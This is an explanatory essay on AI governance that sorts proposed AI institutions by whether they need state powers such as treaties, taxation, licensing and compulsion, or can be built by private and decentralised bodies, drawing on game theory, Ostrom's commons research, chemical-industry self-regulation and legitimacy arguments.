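# Which AI Institutions Need State Authority and Which Private Actors Can Build

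## State authority, private bodies and decentralised bodies

AI governance is the work of making rules for artificial intelligence and getting people to follow them. Governments do some of this work, as do companies, non-profits, insurers, auditors and the loose groups of engineers who write technical standards. People who propose new AI institutions often don't specify who should build them. Some of these institutions would be useless without a government's power to punish, tax or sign treaties. Others don't need a government, and waiting for one only delays them, since a public body can have a long build time (the time from the first formal proposal to the day the institution can do its work).

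No single group holds all the power over AI. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, points out that states can regulate markets and control strategic inputs such as advanced chips. A small number of private firms, chiefly the frontier developers that train the most capable AI models, decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

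### Institutions and their functions

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that performs a function, such as auditing companies or paying out a dividend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* explains that sociologists use the word more loosely, for governments, families, languages and hospitals. The entry narrows it to a structure of roles, each with its own tasks and rules for performing them. An institution therefore need not be a single organisation, and several bodies can share a function. One body can also perform more than one function.

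The definition does not include punishment. Jon Elster, a social theorist, holds that formal sanctions are a necessary feature of institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample, which is long-standing informal trade between members of different societies who have no common law and no enforced rules. The counterexample seems right. This matters because, on Elster's view, a technical standard that nobody enforces would not count as an institution.

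If institutions are defined by function, the question of whether AI safety needs the state should be asked separately for each function. A safety regime might aim to stop developers from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A legislature could set the goal by deciding how much risk is too much, university researchers could write the tests, an auditing firm could run them and a newspaper could publish the results. It is harder for a private body to punish a developer that fails the tests and releases the model anyway. A private association can expel the developer or refuse to deal with it, but it cannot fine a company that never agreed to its rules.

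Google DeepMind (2023) followed the same order in its work on international institutions with OpenAI and several universities. It first identified the benefits and risks that need managing, then the functions needed to manage them, and then the organisations best able to perform those functions. People may be tempted to start with an organisation they admire and then look for a job for it. Chesterman lists popular models for a global AI body, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

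The US government sorts its own work in much the same way. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued a letter on which work agencies must reserve for their own employees. Under the letter, agencies should sort individual tasks, because one function often contains several. When an agency chooses a supplier, for example, only a federal employee may award the contract, but a contractor may draft the technical evaluation. The letter's rules on inspections bear directly on AI. Only federal employees may approve federal licences and inspections, but contractors may provide inspection services under close supervision.

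The letter covers only who does the federal government's own work, so it cannot settle what private people may set up by themselves. Its core definition, a function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it, is close to circular, so the lists are more useful.

### The powers that only a state holds

State authority consists of several powers, and an institution may need only one of them. Five of these powers matter for AI.

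The most familiar form of state authority is the power to compel and punish, which lets a government impose rules on parties who would rather not follow them. California used this power in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to Governor Newsom's office (2025), the law creates a civil penalty for noncompliance that the state's Attorney General can enforce.

Governments can also tax and spend. A national dividend funded by a levy on AI profits would depend on this power, because a company can give away its own money and a charity can collect from willing donors, but neither can force another company to pay. Private contractors can still pursue debts without deciding who owes what. OFPP reserves the collection and control of taxes and fines to federal employees, but notes that some statutes authorise private collection contractors.

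Only a state can bind its country by treaty. One AI example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, concluded at Vilnius in September 2024. An agreement between two companies in rival countries does not bind either government.

States also have the less visible power to grant or withhold legal status through licences, permits and exemptions. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which Senator McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems under a public licence. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for their independence. Anyone can call themselves an auditor, but only the state can add an auditor to the registry or remove one.

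The last power is to demand secret information. This is a form of compulsion, but it deserves separate treatment because so much AI oversight depends on facts that only developers have. A private auditor sees only what its client agrees to show. SB 53 created a mechanism for frontier developers and members of the public to report potential critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law's civil penalty gives developers a reason to comply. At the federal level, Chesterman writes that as of mid-2026 the Trump administration had provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but on a voluntary basis, so the government was asking for access as a private body could.

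An institution built on state authority depends on whoever is in office, because a government may hold a power and not use it. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work). Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips.

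### What private and decentralised bodies use instead

A private body is a company, association or non-profit that works through contract, membership, money and reputation. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, counts an organisation as private if private people created it and it operates outside the formal organisation of government. Its motive is irrelevant, so a religious charity and a hedge fund are both private. Private bodies also need not be run by the AI industry. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, Dean Ball argues that the United States should for now rely on private governance of AI at least as much as on law, and that private institutions can and should include people from well outside the companies.

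Private tools such as contracts, membership and reputation can be strong. Jessica Green, a political scientist, writes in The Regulatory Review that Walmart has sustainability standards for more than two hundred products and requires its suppliers to meet them or lose its business. A small supplier may fear that loss as much as it fears any regulator. An association can offer membership and expel those who break its rules. Reputation helps to explain the spread of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of emissions accounting rules that two non-governmental organisations created and that became the standard for companies.

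Money influences developers through prices, as when an insurer charges a careless developer more. But Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for harm. A private body can also withhold only what it has, so a supplier willing to lose Walmart's business can ignore Walmart's rules, and an auditor has no power over a developer that wants nothing from it.

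A decentralised body is an arrangement, such as an open technical standard, that has no single owner and that people can choose to adopt or leave. The internet is the usual example. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, attributes the internet's resilience to interoperable standards, distributed institutions and shared technical practices. People follow such standards without enforcement because each user gains by matching the others, and a computer that used its own protocol could not communicate with the rest. The people who write a standard are also under some pressure to make it good, because users can leave a bad one.

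It works much less well when a rule burdens those who follow it and benefits everyone else. The easiest course is then to free ride, enjoying the benefit while others carry the burden. Hadfield and Freedman see this kind of limit in the internet's history, where shared governance coordinated the technology but could not deal with misinformation or harmful content.

### Delegated oversight

Many institutions mix these types. In delegated oversight, for example, private bodies carry out oversight under a licence or power that the state grants and can withdraw. In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

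Green's distinction in The Regulatory Review between delegated and entrepreneurial private authority helps to classify such bodies. Authority is delegated when states transfer a task to private actors, and entrepreneurial when private actors write rules and then persuade others to adopt them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is entrepreneurial, whereas states delegated to private firms the monitoring of carbon-offset projects under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, Green found that states delegated persistently but sparingly, and kept careful control when they did. She also found that delegation tends to appear when powerful states agree and a strong international body can monitor the private actors, while entrepreneurial rules emerge when states disagree. AI differs greatly from carbon accounting, but if the pattern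 holds, entrepreneurial standards will come before delegated ones at the global level.

Hadfield and Freedman distinguish delegated oversight from self-regulation because the overseer needs a licence, which can be revoked. Self-regulation lacks that check because the regulator and the regulated are the same people. Their essay is advocacy as well as analysis. Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and Ball wrote his essay when he took up a consulting role at Fathom. The point about licences still holds, because the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision already works this way.

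Delegation creates a problem that licensing does not remove. *The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a trade-off between competence and control that faces anyone who governs through others. Competent agents are hard to control because the governor needs what they know, and tight control stops them from using or developing their competence. OFPP raised the same concern about contractors, warning that an official's approval must not become a "rubber stamp" on work that the government cannot evaluate. This looks like a serious danger in AI, where most of the expertise is in the companies. A government that cannot tell a good auditor from a bad one will rarely know when to withdraw a licence.

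### Three senses of "requires state authority"

Someone who says that an institution needs the state may mean that no one else could do its work, that others could do it only badly, or that others could do it but should not. Each of these claims needs a different kind of support.

Whether only a state can perform an act depends on the act's legal status. A company cannot ratify a treaty, for example, even if it hires diplomats. The US Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) gives three examples of work that is governmental by its nature: arresting a person, sentencing a convict to prison, and officially representing the country in an intergovernmental body.

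The claim that private bodies can do a job only badly is about results, so evidence can overturn it. Hadfield and Freedman rely on this claim when they say that self-governing AI companies face a conflict of interest and no real enforcement beyond damage to their reputation. Volokh suggests testing such arguments against an imagined defender of private provision, who answers every past failure with a better contract or closer monitoring. If private safety tests fail because developers pick lenient testers, the defender will propose that someone else pick the testers. Volokh allows that voters may still reject the scheme actually on offer, since an imaginary improvement is no reason to accept a bad proposal. But one bad scheme doesn't show that only the state could ever do the job.

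The claim that private actors should not run some institutions is a moral one, and it holds even if the private version works well. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009) is an example. Israel's parliament had authorised one privately run prison, and the court struck the law down by eight votes to one. Most of the majority held that giving a profit-making company the power of imprisonment in itself violated the inmates' liberty and dignity. They did not base the decision on a prediction that private guards would treat inmates worse, because nobody could be certain of that. Justice Levy, dissenting, thought that the state had merely exchanged its powers for supervisory ones, and that the court should wait and see how the prison performed.

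Volokh thinks the majority somewhat unfairly compared an ideal public service with a greedy private one. A contractor might be run by former prison officials who care about the work, and a public guard might care only about the pay. In *Inherently Public Goods*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that private entities cannot provide certain goods even in principle, which is a stronger claim than that they should not. A review in Jotwell explains that, on their view, one must settle this conceptual question before comparing efficiency. Volokh, who says he judges institutions by their results, finds their case unconvincing.

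If a panel of engineers paid by developers decided how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept, Hadfield and Freedman would object that companies were choosing values for everyone else, even if the panel chose sensibly. Their objection is about legitimacy, the right to decide on other people's behalf, so hiring better engineers would not answer it.

The table sorts six possible AI institutions along these lines. Its entries are first guesses. The entry for the slowdown pact is the least certain, because companies can sign one, but it may not hold if a rival stays out.

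| Institution | Who would run it | State power it needs | Sense in which it requires the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to restrain an AI arms race | States | Bind the country by treaty | No one else could |
| Pact among frontier developers to slow down | Private body | Perhaps none to sign it; compulsion to bind outsiders | Others could, perhaps only badly |
| Dividend to every resident from a levy on AI profits | State | Tax and spend | No one else could |
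| Safety tests by licensed auditors | Private bodies, as delegated oversight | Grant legal status; demand secret information | Others could test, perhaps badly; perhaps they should not set the pass mark |
| Insurance against harm from AI | Private insurers | Compel and punish, through liability law | No one else could make the liability rules |
| Open standard for connecting AI systems | Decentralised body | None | It does not |

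## When an institution needs state authority

People give two main reasons for handing a function to the state. The first is compliance, because some rules are useless if anyone important ignores them, and a government can punish people who never agreed to the rules. The second is legitimacy, because some decisions affect everyone, and a private body may have no right to make them. A function can need the state for only one of these reasons, though the two are easy to confuse.

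### Binding the unwilling

Binding the unwilling means making a rule hold for parties who would rather not follow it. The argument that this takes a state has three premises:

1. The function fails unless nearly everyone complies.
2. Someone gains by not complying, even when everyone else complies.
3. No private sanction costs that party more than it gains.

If all three are true, then contracts, membership and reputation will not be enough, and the function needs the power to compel.

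The first premise is true of fewer functions than one might expect. Suppose that ten developers can each build a model able to help someone make a biological weapon. If nine of them hold the model back and the tenth releases it, the public is hardly any safer. But if nine of the ten carry insurance, insurers can compensate the people those nine harm, whatever the tenth does. Auditing a single developer also has some value, because the public learns about that developer.

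The third premise compares what a rule-breaker can expect to lose from a private sanction, allowing for the chance that nobody notices, with what they gain by breaking the rule. The sanction only has to make the expected loss larger than the gain, so it doesn't have to be as frightening as prison.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that a government would do better, and this assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the three premises. A government cannot easily bind a developer outside its jurisdiction, and it cannot punish a violation it never discovers.

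### Coordination problems and free-rider problems

The second premise is false for coordination problems, where everyone wants to do what the others do. Once the parties settle on a rule, nobody gains by deviating from it. Hadfield and Freedman cite the American railways, which used a private body called the General Time Convention to standardise time zones, track gauges and signalling. The railways didn't need the threat of fines to match their neighbours, and the same is true of internet protocols.

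Coordination can still be hard. Companies may fight over which standard to adopt, because the company whose standard is chosen avoids the cost of switching. But a private body can often host these negotiations, and once companies agree on a standard, they mostly keep to it without enforcement.

In a free-rider problem, each party does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone kept it. Fishing grounds are the standard example. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel economics prize for her work on shared resources, called them common-pool resources, meaning that it is difficult to keep people out and that what one person takes is no longer there for the others. A fisherman who catches less bears the whole loss himself but shares the benefit with everyone. Ostrom (1998) points out in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*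 that free riding also discourages people who would gladly cut back if others did, because they don't want to make sacrifices that benefit free riders.

### A race between two developers

A simple game makes the difference precise. Two developers each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The table shows what each one earns, in arbitrary units, with the first developer's earnings listed first.

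| | Second developer is careful | Second developer rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **First developer rushes** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the developers play only once, each should rush, because rushing earns 10 instead of 6 against a careful rival and 3 instead of 0 against a rival that rushes. Both therefore rush and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers could promise each other to be careful, but the promise would not change the payoffs in the table, so each would still earn more by rushing.

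Repetition can change the result. Suppose that the developers expect to meet again round after round, and they agree that if either of them ever rushes, the other will rush in every later round. Let *d* be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with this one, so that with a weight of 0.9, ten units next round are worth nine now. Keeping the pact earns 6 in every round, which adds up to 6/(1 − *d*). Cheating earns 10 once and 3 in every round after that, which adds up to 10 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d* gives the condition for the pact to hold:

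6 ≥ 10 − 7*d*, or *d* ≥ 4/7

A developer that cheats gains 4 now and loses 3 in every later round, so the pact holds if developers value each round at least about 0.57 times as much as the one before it.

The race may also end, for example because one company gets too far ahead for the other to catch up. If the chance of this is 10% after each round, a developer that started with a weight of 0.9 should multiply it by 0.9, the chance of another round. This gives 0.81, and the pact survives. If the chance is 40%, the weight falls to 0.54 and cheating becomes the better choice. The pact breaks down once the chance exceeds about 36%. Two companies could therefore keep an agreement for years and abandon it when they come to believe that the race is nearly over, even if neither has become greedier. This calculation also overstates the pact's stability, because it ignores any lasting prize for the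 company that is ahead at the end.

Secrecy weakens a pact too. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheat collects 10 twice, and the weight must be at least the square root of 4/7, about 0.76. If it goes unnoticed for three, the weight must be at least 0.83, so the pact that survived a 10% chance of the race ending would fail. A private auditor could help by catching cheating sooner, without punishing anyone, if both developers let it in.

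Suppose a government fines any developer that rushes, and the fine is above 4. Rushing then earns less than 6 against a careful rival, where care would earn 6, and less than −1 against a rival that also rushes, where care would earn 0. Care is therefore the best choice in a single round, whatever the other developer does. The developers need not trust each other or value the future. But the fine has to be reasonably certain. If the government catches only one violation in four, the fine must be above 16.

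A supplier or customer that could take away more than 4 would have the same effect as a government fine, so whether the third premise is true depends on the facts of each case.

The same goes for the second premise. Suppose that a reckless release would probably cause an accident that damages the developer, so that rushing alone earns 5 instead of 10. A developer that expects its rival to be careful now prefers to be careful too, because 6 is more than 5. It still prefers to rush if it expects its rival to rush, because 3 is more than 0. Such developers need assurance that their rivals will be careful more than they need the threat of punishment, and a private body might be able to provide that assurance. People who disagree about whether AI companies need a government to restrain them may be disagreeing about whether rushing alone earns closer to 5 or to 10.

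### Agreements with and without fines

According to the standard theory, talk should make no difference in a free-rider problem that occurs once or repeats a known number of times, because nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, using agreements alone, fines alone, and both together. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* that covenants without a sword to enforce them are only words.

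In each round of an experiment, eight people at computer terminals divided tokens between two investments. One paid a fixed return. The other was a shared resource, like a fishery, whose return depended on how much the whole group invested. The group could earn the most by investing a total of 36 tokens in the shared resource, but theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64 and lose much of the possible gain. Players who could not communicate did even worse than predicted. Groups with 10 tokens per person earned 37% of the maximum, and groups with 25 tokens per person, who could overuse the resource more, made a small loss.

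After ten rounds, some groups were allowed to talk face to face before each further round. Players still chose in private and learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. The 10-token groups now earned close to 100% of the maximum, and players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 opportunities, or about 5%. They could not fine anyone, but they could complain. According to Ostrom, remarks like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to make cheaters comply.

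The 25-token groups faced more temptation, so the researchers used them to study fines. A player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The theory predicted that nobody would do so, because the player who pays bears the cost and the whole group benefits. The table gives Ostrom's 1998 figures, except for the 90%, which comes from her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009).

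| Rules for the 25-token groups | Share of the maximum earned | Share left after paying for fines | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | −3% | – | – |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | – | 13% |
| Fines without discussion | 39% | The gain disappears | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% | – |
| The group agrees on its own fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |
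| The group could set fines but reaches no agreement | 56% | – | 42% |

The players paid to fine each other, and they did so excessively. Some who had been fined took revenge on people who had done nothing wrong. Fines without discussion therefore achieved almost nothing. Fines worked best in groups that had chosen them together, but only six groups could choose and only four of them did. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with.

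These results are good evidence against the claim that only an outside authority can make people keep agreements. They are weaker evidence about AI. The players risked small sums, all of them were in the room, and no newcomer could enter the game. The experimenters ran the system of fines, so players could not refuse to pay, whereas a company can ignore an association it never joined. Agreements also broke more often when players had more tokens to invest, and a frontier developer has much more at stake than any player had.

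An agreement among developers not to release models that help with biological weapons would fail if they broke 5% of their promises, whereas players breaking 5% of their promises about a fishery would only reduce the catch slightly.

### Farmers, fishermen and forests

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom and her colleagues built a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and some by government agencies. Wai Fung Lam had earlier compared the two kinds of system on their physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the far end, and the size of the harvest. After controlling for differences in environment, Lam found that the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three. The larger database confirmed that they performed better. The farmers met regularly, made their own rules, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers.

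Some governments left shared resources less protected by taking them over. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, and the rules that local users had made lost their legal standing. But the governments lacked the money and staff to monitor what they now owned, so forests that legally belonged to the state were in practice open to anyone. This is clear evidence that a government with the legal power to enforce a rule may still be unable to do so.

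An experiment in Colombia supports the same conclusion. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis asked villagers to choose how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. They let people in five villages talk to each other, and in five others they announced a limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round and a penalty for exceeding it. Ostrom reports that the villagers under the official limit took more than those who could talk. In the game between developers, if the chance of getting caught were 1 in 16, the fine would have to be above 64 to deter violations. A government that cannot inspect often or punish heavily might do better to help the parties reach their own agreement.

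But self-governed commons have features that the AI industry mostly lacks. Ostrom drew up a list of design principles that long-lasting commons shared. Users know who belongs to the group. Most of them can take part in changing the rules, and the monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start very low and grow with repeated violations. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies of these principles, and about two-thirds supported them.

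Frontier developers are few, which makes it easier for them to regulate themselves. But the group has no lasting boundary, because a new company can enter from another country and need not accept the incumbents' rules. Developers also cannot see what their rivals are training, whereas farmers who share an irrigation system can see when a neighbour opens a sluice at the wrong time. And a company that believes the AI race will soon be over lacks the farmers' reason for patience, which is that they expect to need the same water in twenty years.

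Mild penalties are another difficulty. The pact between the two developers relied on permanent retaliation, and Ostrom and her colleagues found no commons whose users punished each other that way. If retaliation lasts only one round, the cheat gains 4 and loses at most 3, so the pact never holds. Two rounds are enough only if the weight on the next round is at least about 0.76. Mild penalties suit neighbours who also have friendships and reputations to protect, but they are less likely to restrain a company for which one early release could be worth billions of dollars.

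Even successful commons relied on the state to some extent. One of the design principles is that the government recognises the users' right to make their own rules. Companies may lack that recognition, because antitrust law can forbid competitors from punishing each other for breaking a joint agreement.

### The chemical industry without an iron fist

Chemical companies resemble AI developers more than farmers do. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

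Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from reducing pollution to preparing for emergencies. A company had to commit to reducing waste, for example, but could choose its own target. Members assessed their own progress every year, and the programme required no outside check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet its requirements.

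King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions that companies had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry, then compared companies that belonged to Responsible Care with companies that did not.

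Companies with high emissions for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. This is partly because that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox reasonably concluded that the programme had probably not made its members improve faster, and urged caution about saying it had slowed them down.

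Another reason for caution is that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, also fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good indirectly.

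Two familiar problems could explain why Responsible Care did so little for its members. One is adverse selection, where bad performers join to look good. The other is moral hazard, where companies stop trying once membership protects them. If every member can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), an Australian study of the chemical industry, had already identified weaknesses of this kind in the program.

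Expulsion was also a weak threat. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that a company can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without being a member. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, not only the company at fault. The third premise therefore seems true of Responsible Care.

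King and Lenox also point out that fishermen suffer directly when the fish run out, while chemical companies stood to lose their shared reputation. An association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. AI companies that start a similar scheme face the same risk. They would have more reason than chemical companies to solve the real problem if they thought a disaster would hurt them too, and less if they mainly feared bad publicity.

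The nuclear industry did better with a private body backed by a government. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to deal with, and regulation had already weakened competition between them. It could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and the commission then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. So a private body can do most of the persuading and inspecting, as long as someone else can punish the few members that won't comply.

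King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. These could be independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press rather than officials. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. But outsiders need information to judge companies, and King and Lenox had it only because a law made the chemical companies report their emissions.

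### Companies that can cut off a developer

The companies that supply chips and cloud computing are the most promising candidates to impose a strong private sanction in AI, because frontier developers need enormous amounts of both. A cloud company that cut off a developer midway through training a model could harm the developer far more than an association could by expelling it. In the game, a supplier might easily take away more than 4.

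A supplier might not punish a customer, because it would lose the sale while everyone shared the benefit of a safer industry. This is a free-rider problem. The players in Ostrom's experiments punished each other anyway, but they did so less when punishing cost more. A chip or cloud company would lose the most money by punishing its largest customers, which include the frontier developers that matter most. A supplier may also own shares in a developer or compete with it.

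Suppliers would also have to act together, because if one cloud company refuses to serve a reckless developer, another can take the business. Developers that design their own chips or own their data centres, as Google does, depend less on outside suppliers. A chip company has little control over chips it has already delivered, though a cloud company can switch off access at any time. Neither automatically knows how carefully a customer tests its models.

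So the third premise is not obviously true for AI, but building an institution on the hope that it is false would be risky. Suppliers' power is most credible when something requires them to use it, such as a law or a contract that binds them all. Governments already use the same bottleneck when they impose export controls on chips.

A supplier that used this power on its own initiative would create a different problem, because its unelected managers would be deciding how much risk other people should bear.

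### The argument from legitimacy

Hadfield and Freedman's case for the state rests mainly on legitimacy. They distinguish a technical deficit from a democratic one. Governments lack the detailed and often secret knowledge needed to turn a demand for safe AI into workable requirements. Companies have the knowledge, but they also decide what their systems optimise for, whose data they train on and which risks they accept, and these are choices about values. The argument can be put in four steps:

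1. Some decisions about AI are choices between values, such as how much danger to accept in return for faster innovation.
2. These decisions affect people who have no say in the companies that build AI.
3. Only a body that answers to those people may make such choices for them.
4. Only a government answers to them in that way.

Unlike the argument about compliance, this one applies even if every developer would willingly obey a private rule, because the body that sets the rule represents only its own members.

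Hadfield and Freedman conclude from this that only government can make the value choices on behalf of the public, set minimum requirements for every developer, define who is liable for harm, and license the organisations that check developers. But these four tasks need the state for different reasons, and only the first depends purely on legitimacy.

Universal minimum requirements mostly serve to bind developers who wouldn't accept them voluntarily. Hadfield and Freedman want government to specify an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and leave the method to others. Such a requirement keeps a careless developer from undercutting a careful one. In the game between two developers, it removes the outcome in which the careful one earns 0.

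Liability needs state authority. Two companies can agree by contract which of them pays if a product fails, but a stranger harmed by the product has signed no contract, so only a court or a statute can give that person a claim.

The case for state licences is weaker. Private bodies accredit hospitals and certify products without any power to license. An independent association could accredit AI auditors and withdraw its approval from bad ones. The state is needed only to give that accreditation legal force, for example by requiring an audit by an accredited auditor before a model can be sold.

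Hadfield and Freedman also claim that private expertise rests on public authority in every durable case they discuss. They mention fire safety codes, which the private National Fire Protection Association writes and state fire marshals adopt into law. They also say that ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, works under delegation from the US government, but the government ended that arrangement in 2016 and ICANN has kept running the naming system since. A private body may need public authority to get started and later do without it, at least when it mainly solves a coordination problem.

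They warn that voluntary schemes can do harm by weakening political support for binding rules. The history of the Chemical Manufacturers Association gives some support to this worry, since its founders wanted to protect their companies from damaging regulation and it never gave up that aim. But public demand for AI regulation seems strong so far. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The survey result doesn't show whether the same people would reject a private body that did the job well.

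### Undemocratic states and captured regulators

The fourth step is the weakest because many governments do not answer to their people. An authoritarian government can punish a reckless developer as effectively as a democratic one, and perhaps more quickly, so the argument about compliance applies to both. But the argument from legitimacy supports only accountable governments. It gives an authoritarian government no better claim to make value choices than a company has.

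Democratic governments have a smaller version of the same problem. A frontier model affects people worldwide, but only Americans can vote out an American government that sets the risk limit too high. People in Kenya have no more say over that government's decisions than over a company's. A treaty might give them some say if their own government represents them.

Regulators can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they should be regulating. Ostrom criticised the policy textbooks of her time for assuming that resource users were selfish while officials sought the public good. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Officials may put their careers ahead of the public good, just as managers may put their companies ahead of it, and some officials will hope to work for those companies later. The technical deficit that Hadfield and Freedman describe makes capture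 more likely, since officials who depend on companies for facts may also adopt their opinions.

The state has an advantage in legitimacy because voters can remove a government, courts can overrule an agency, and journalists can often obtain its records, while a company's directors answer to its shareholders. But legitimacy that comes from accountability is a matter of degree. A private body that published its reasons, gave seats to people affected by its decisions and let them appeal would have more legitimacy than one run by developers alone. It might even have more than an agency badly captured by the industry it regulates.

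Hadfield and Freedman come close to admitting this. One of their complaints about self-regulation is that private organisations have no time to develop public legitimacy of their own. If time is the obstacle, private bodies can become legitimate but are too slow at it, and public bodies can be slow as well.

The third step still holds despite these objections. People should be able to influence decisions about how much danger they must live with. An elected legislature in a working democracy is usually the best available way to give them that influence, but a government that has state powers does not necessarily have the right to use them.

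### The narrow corridor

AI may also change the state itself, which both arguments treat as fixed. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that free societies live in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. In their account, liberty lasts only while the state and society keep each other in balance.

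Bullock and colleagues worry that artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. They have in mind a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A government with such systems could watch and control people much more cheaply. It could also let machines make many decisions that now depend on officials' judgement. Those machines might carry out every order they received, including unjust orders that an official could refuse.

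The opposite danger is that private groups gain these capabilities faster than the government does. People might stop turning to a state that performs worse than its rivals, and the state might become unable to enforce its laws against them. Good software would not necessarily prevent this. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud detection system correctly identified sham companies. Even after inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

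Bullock and colleagues argue that a state could drift towards despotism or absence, but they do not estimate how likely either outcome is. The possibility still affects both of the earlier arguments. A despotic state may lose its claim to decide for everyone while keeping its power to bind the unwilling, and an absent state may lose that power while keeping the claim. In either case, people could not safely assume that an institution that needs the state today will still have a suitable one in ten years.

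Even when a function needs state authority, the government does not necessarily need every power that might help. To fine a developer for releasing a dangerous model, a government must be able to find out how the model performed in safety tests. It doesn't need to read what millions of users type into the model, although those messages might occasionally be useful. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, meaningful human oversight of automated decisions, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. Private testers working under a public licence could also keep some sensitive information out of the government's hands, but only if the law limits when officials can demand it.

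## Managing an arms race between states

In an AI arms race, each country builds more capable systems largely because it fears that a rival will build them first. Each might prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do too. An institution that manages such a race must get states to commit to limits, verify that they comply, and respond when one cheats.

### Commitment, verification and response

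Commitment relies on a government's power to bind its country by treaty. A promise from one American company would do little to reassure Beijing, because the American government could build the forbidden system in a military laboratory or hire another company to do it. Only the government can make a promise that covers the whole country, including its armed forces. The government also needs the power to compel its own companies, since a treaty that caps the size of AI models is useless if they can exceed the cap.

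Verification relies on the power to demand secret information and share it with a foreign country. A rival worries most about military and intelligence sites, and a government can bar private auditors from them and make it a crime to tell the auditors anything. Governments can also check on each other without permission, using spies and satellites. A commercial satellite can photograph a data centre too, but the picture doesn't show what the computers inside are doing.

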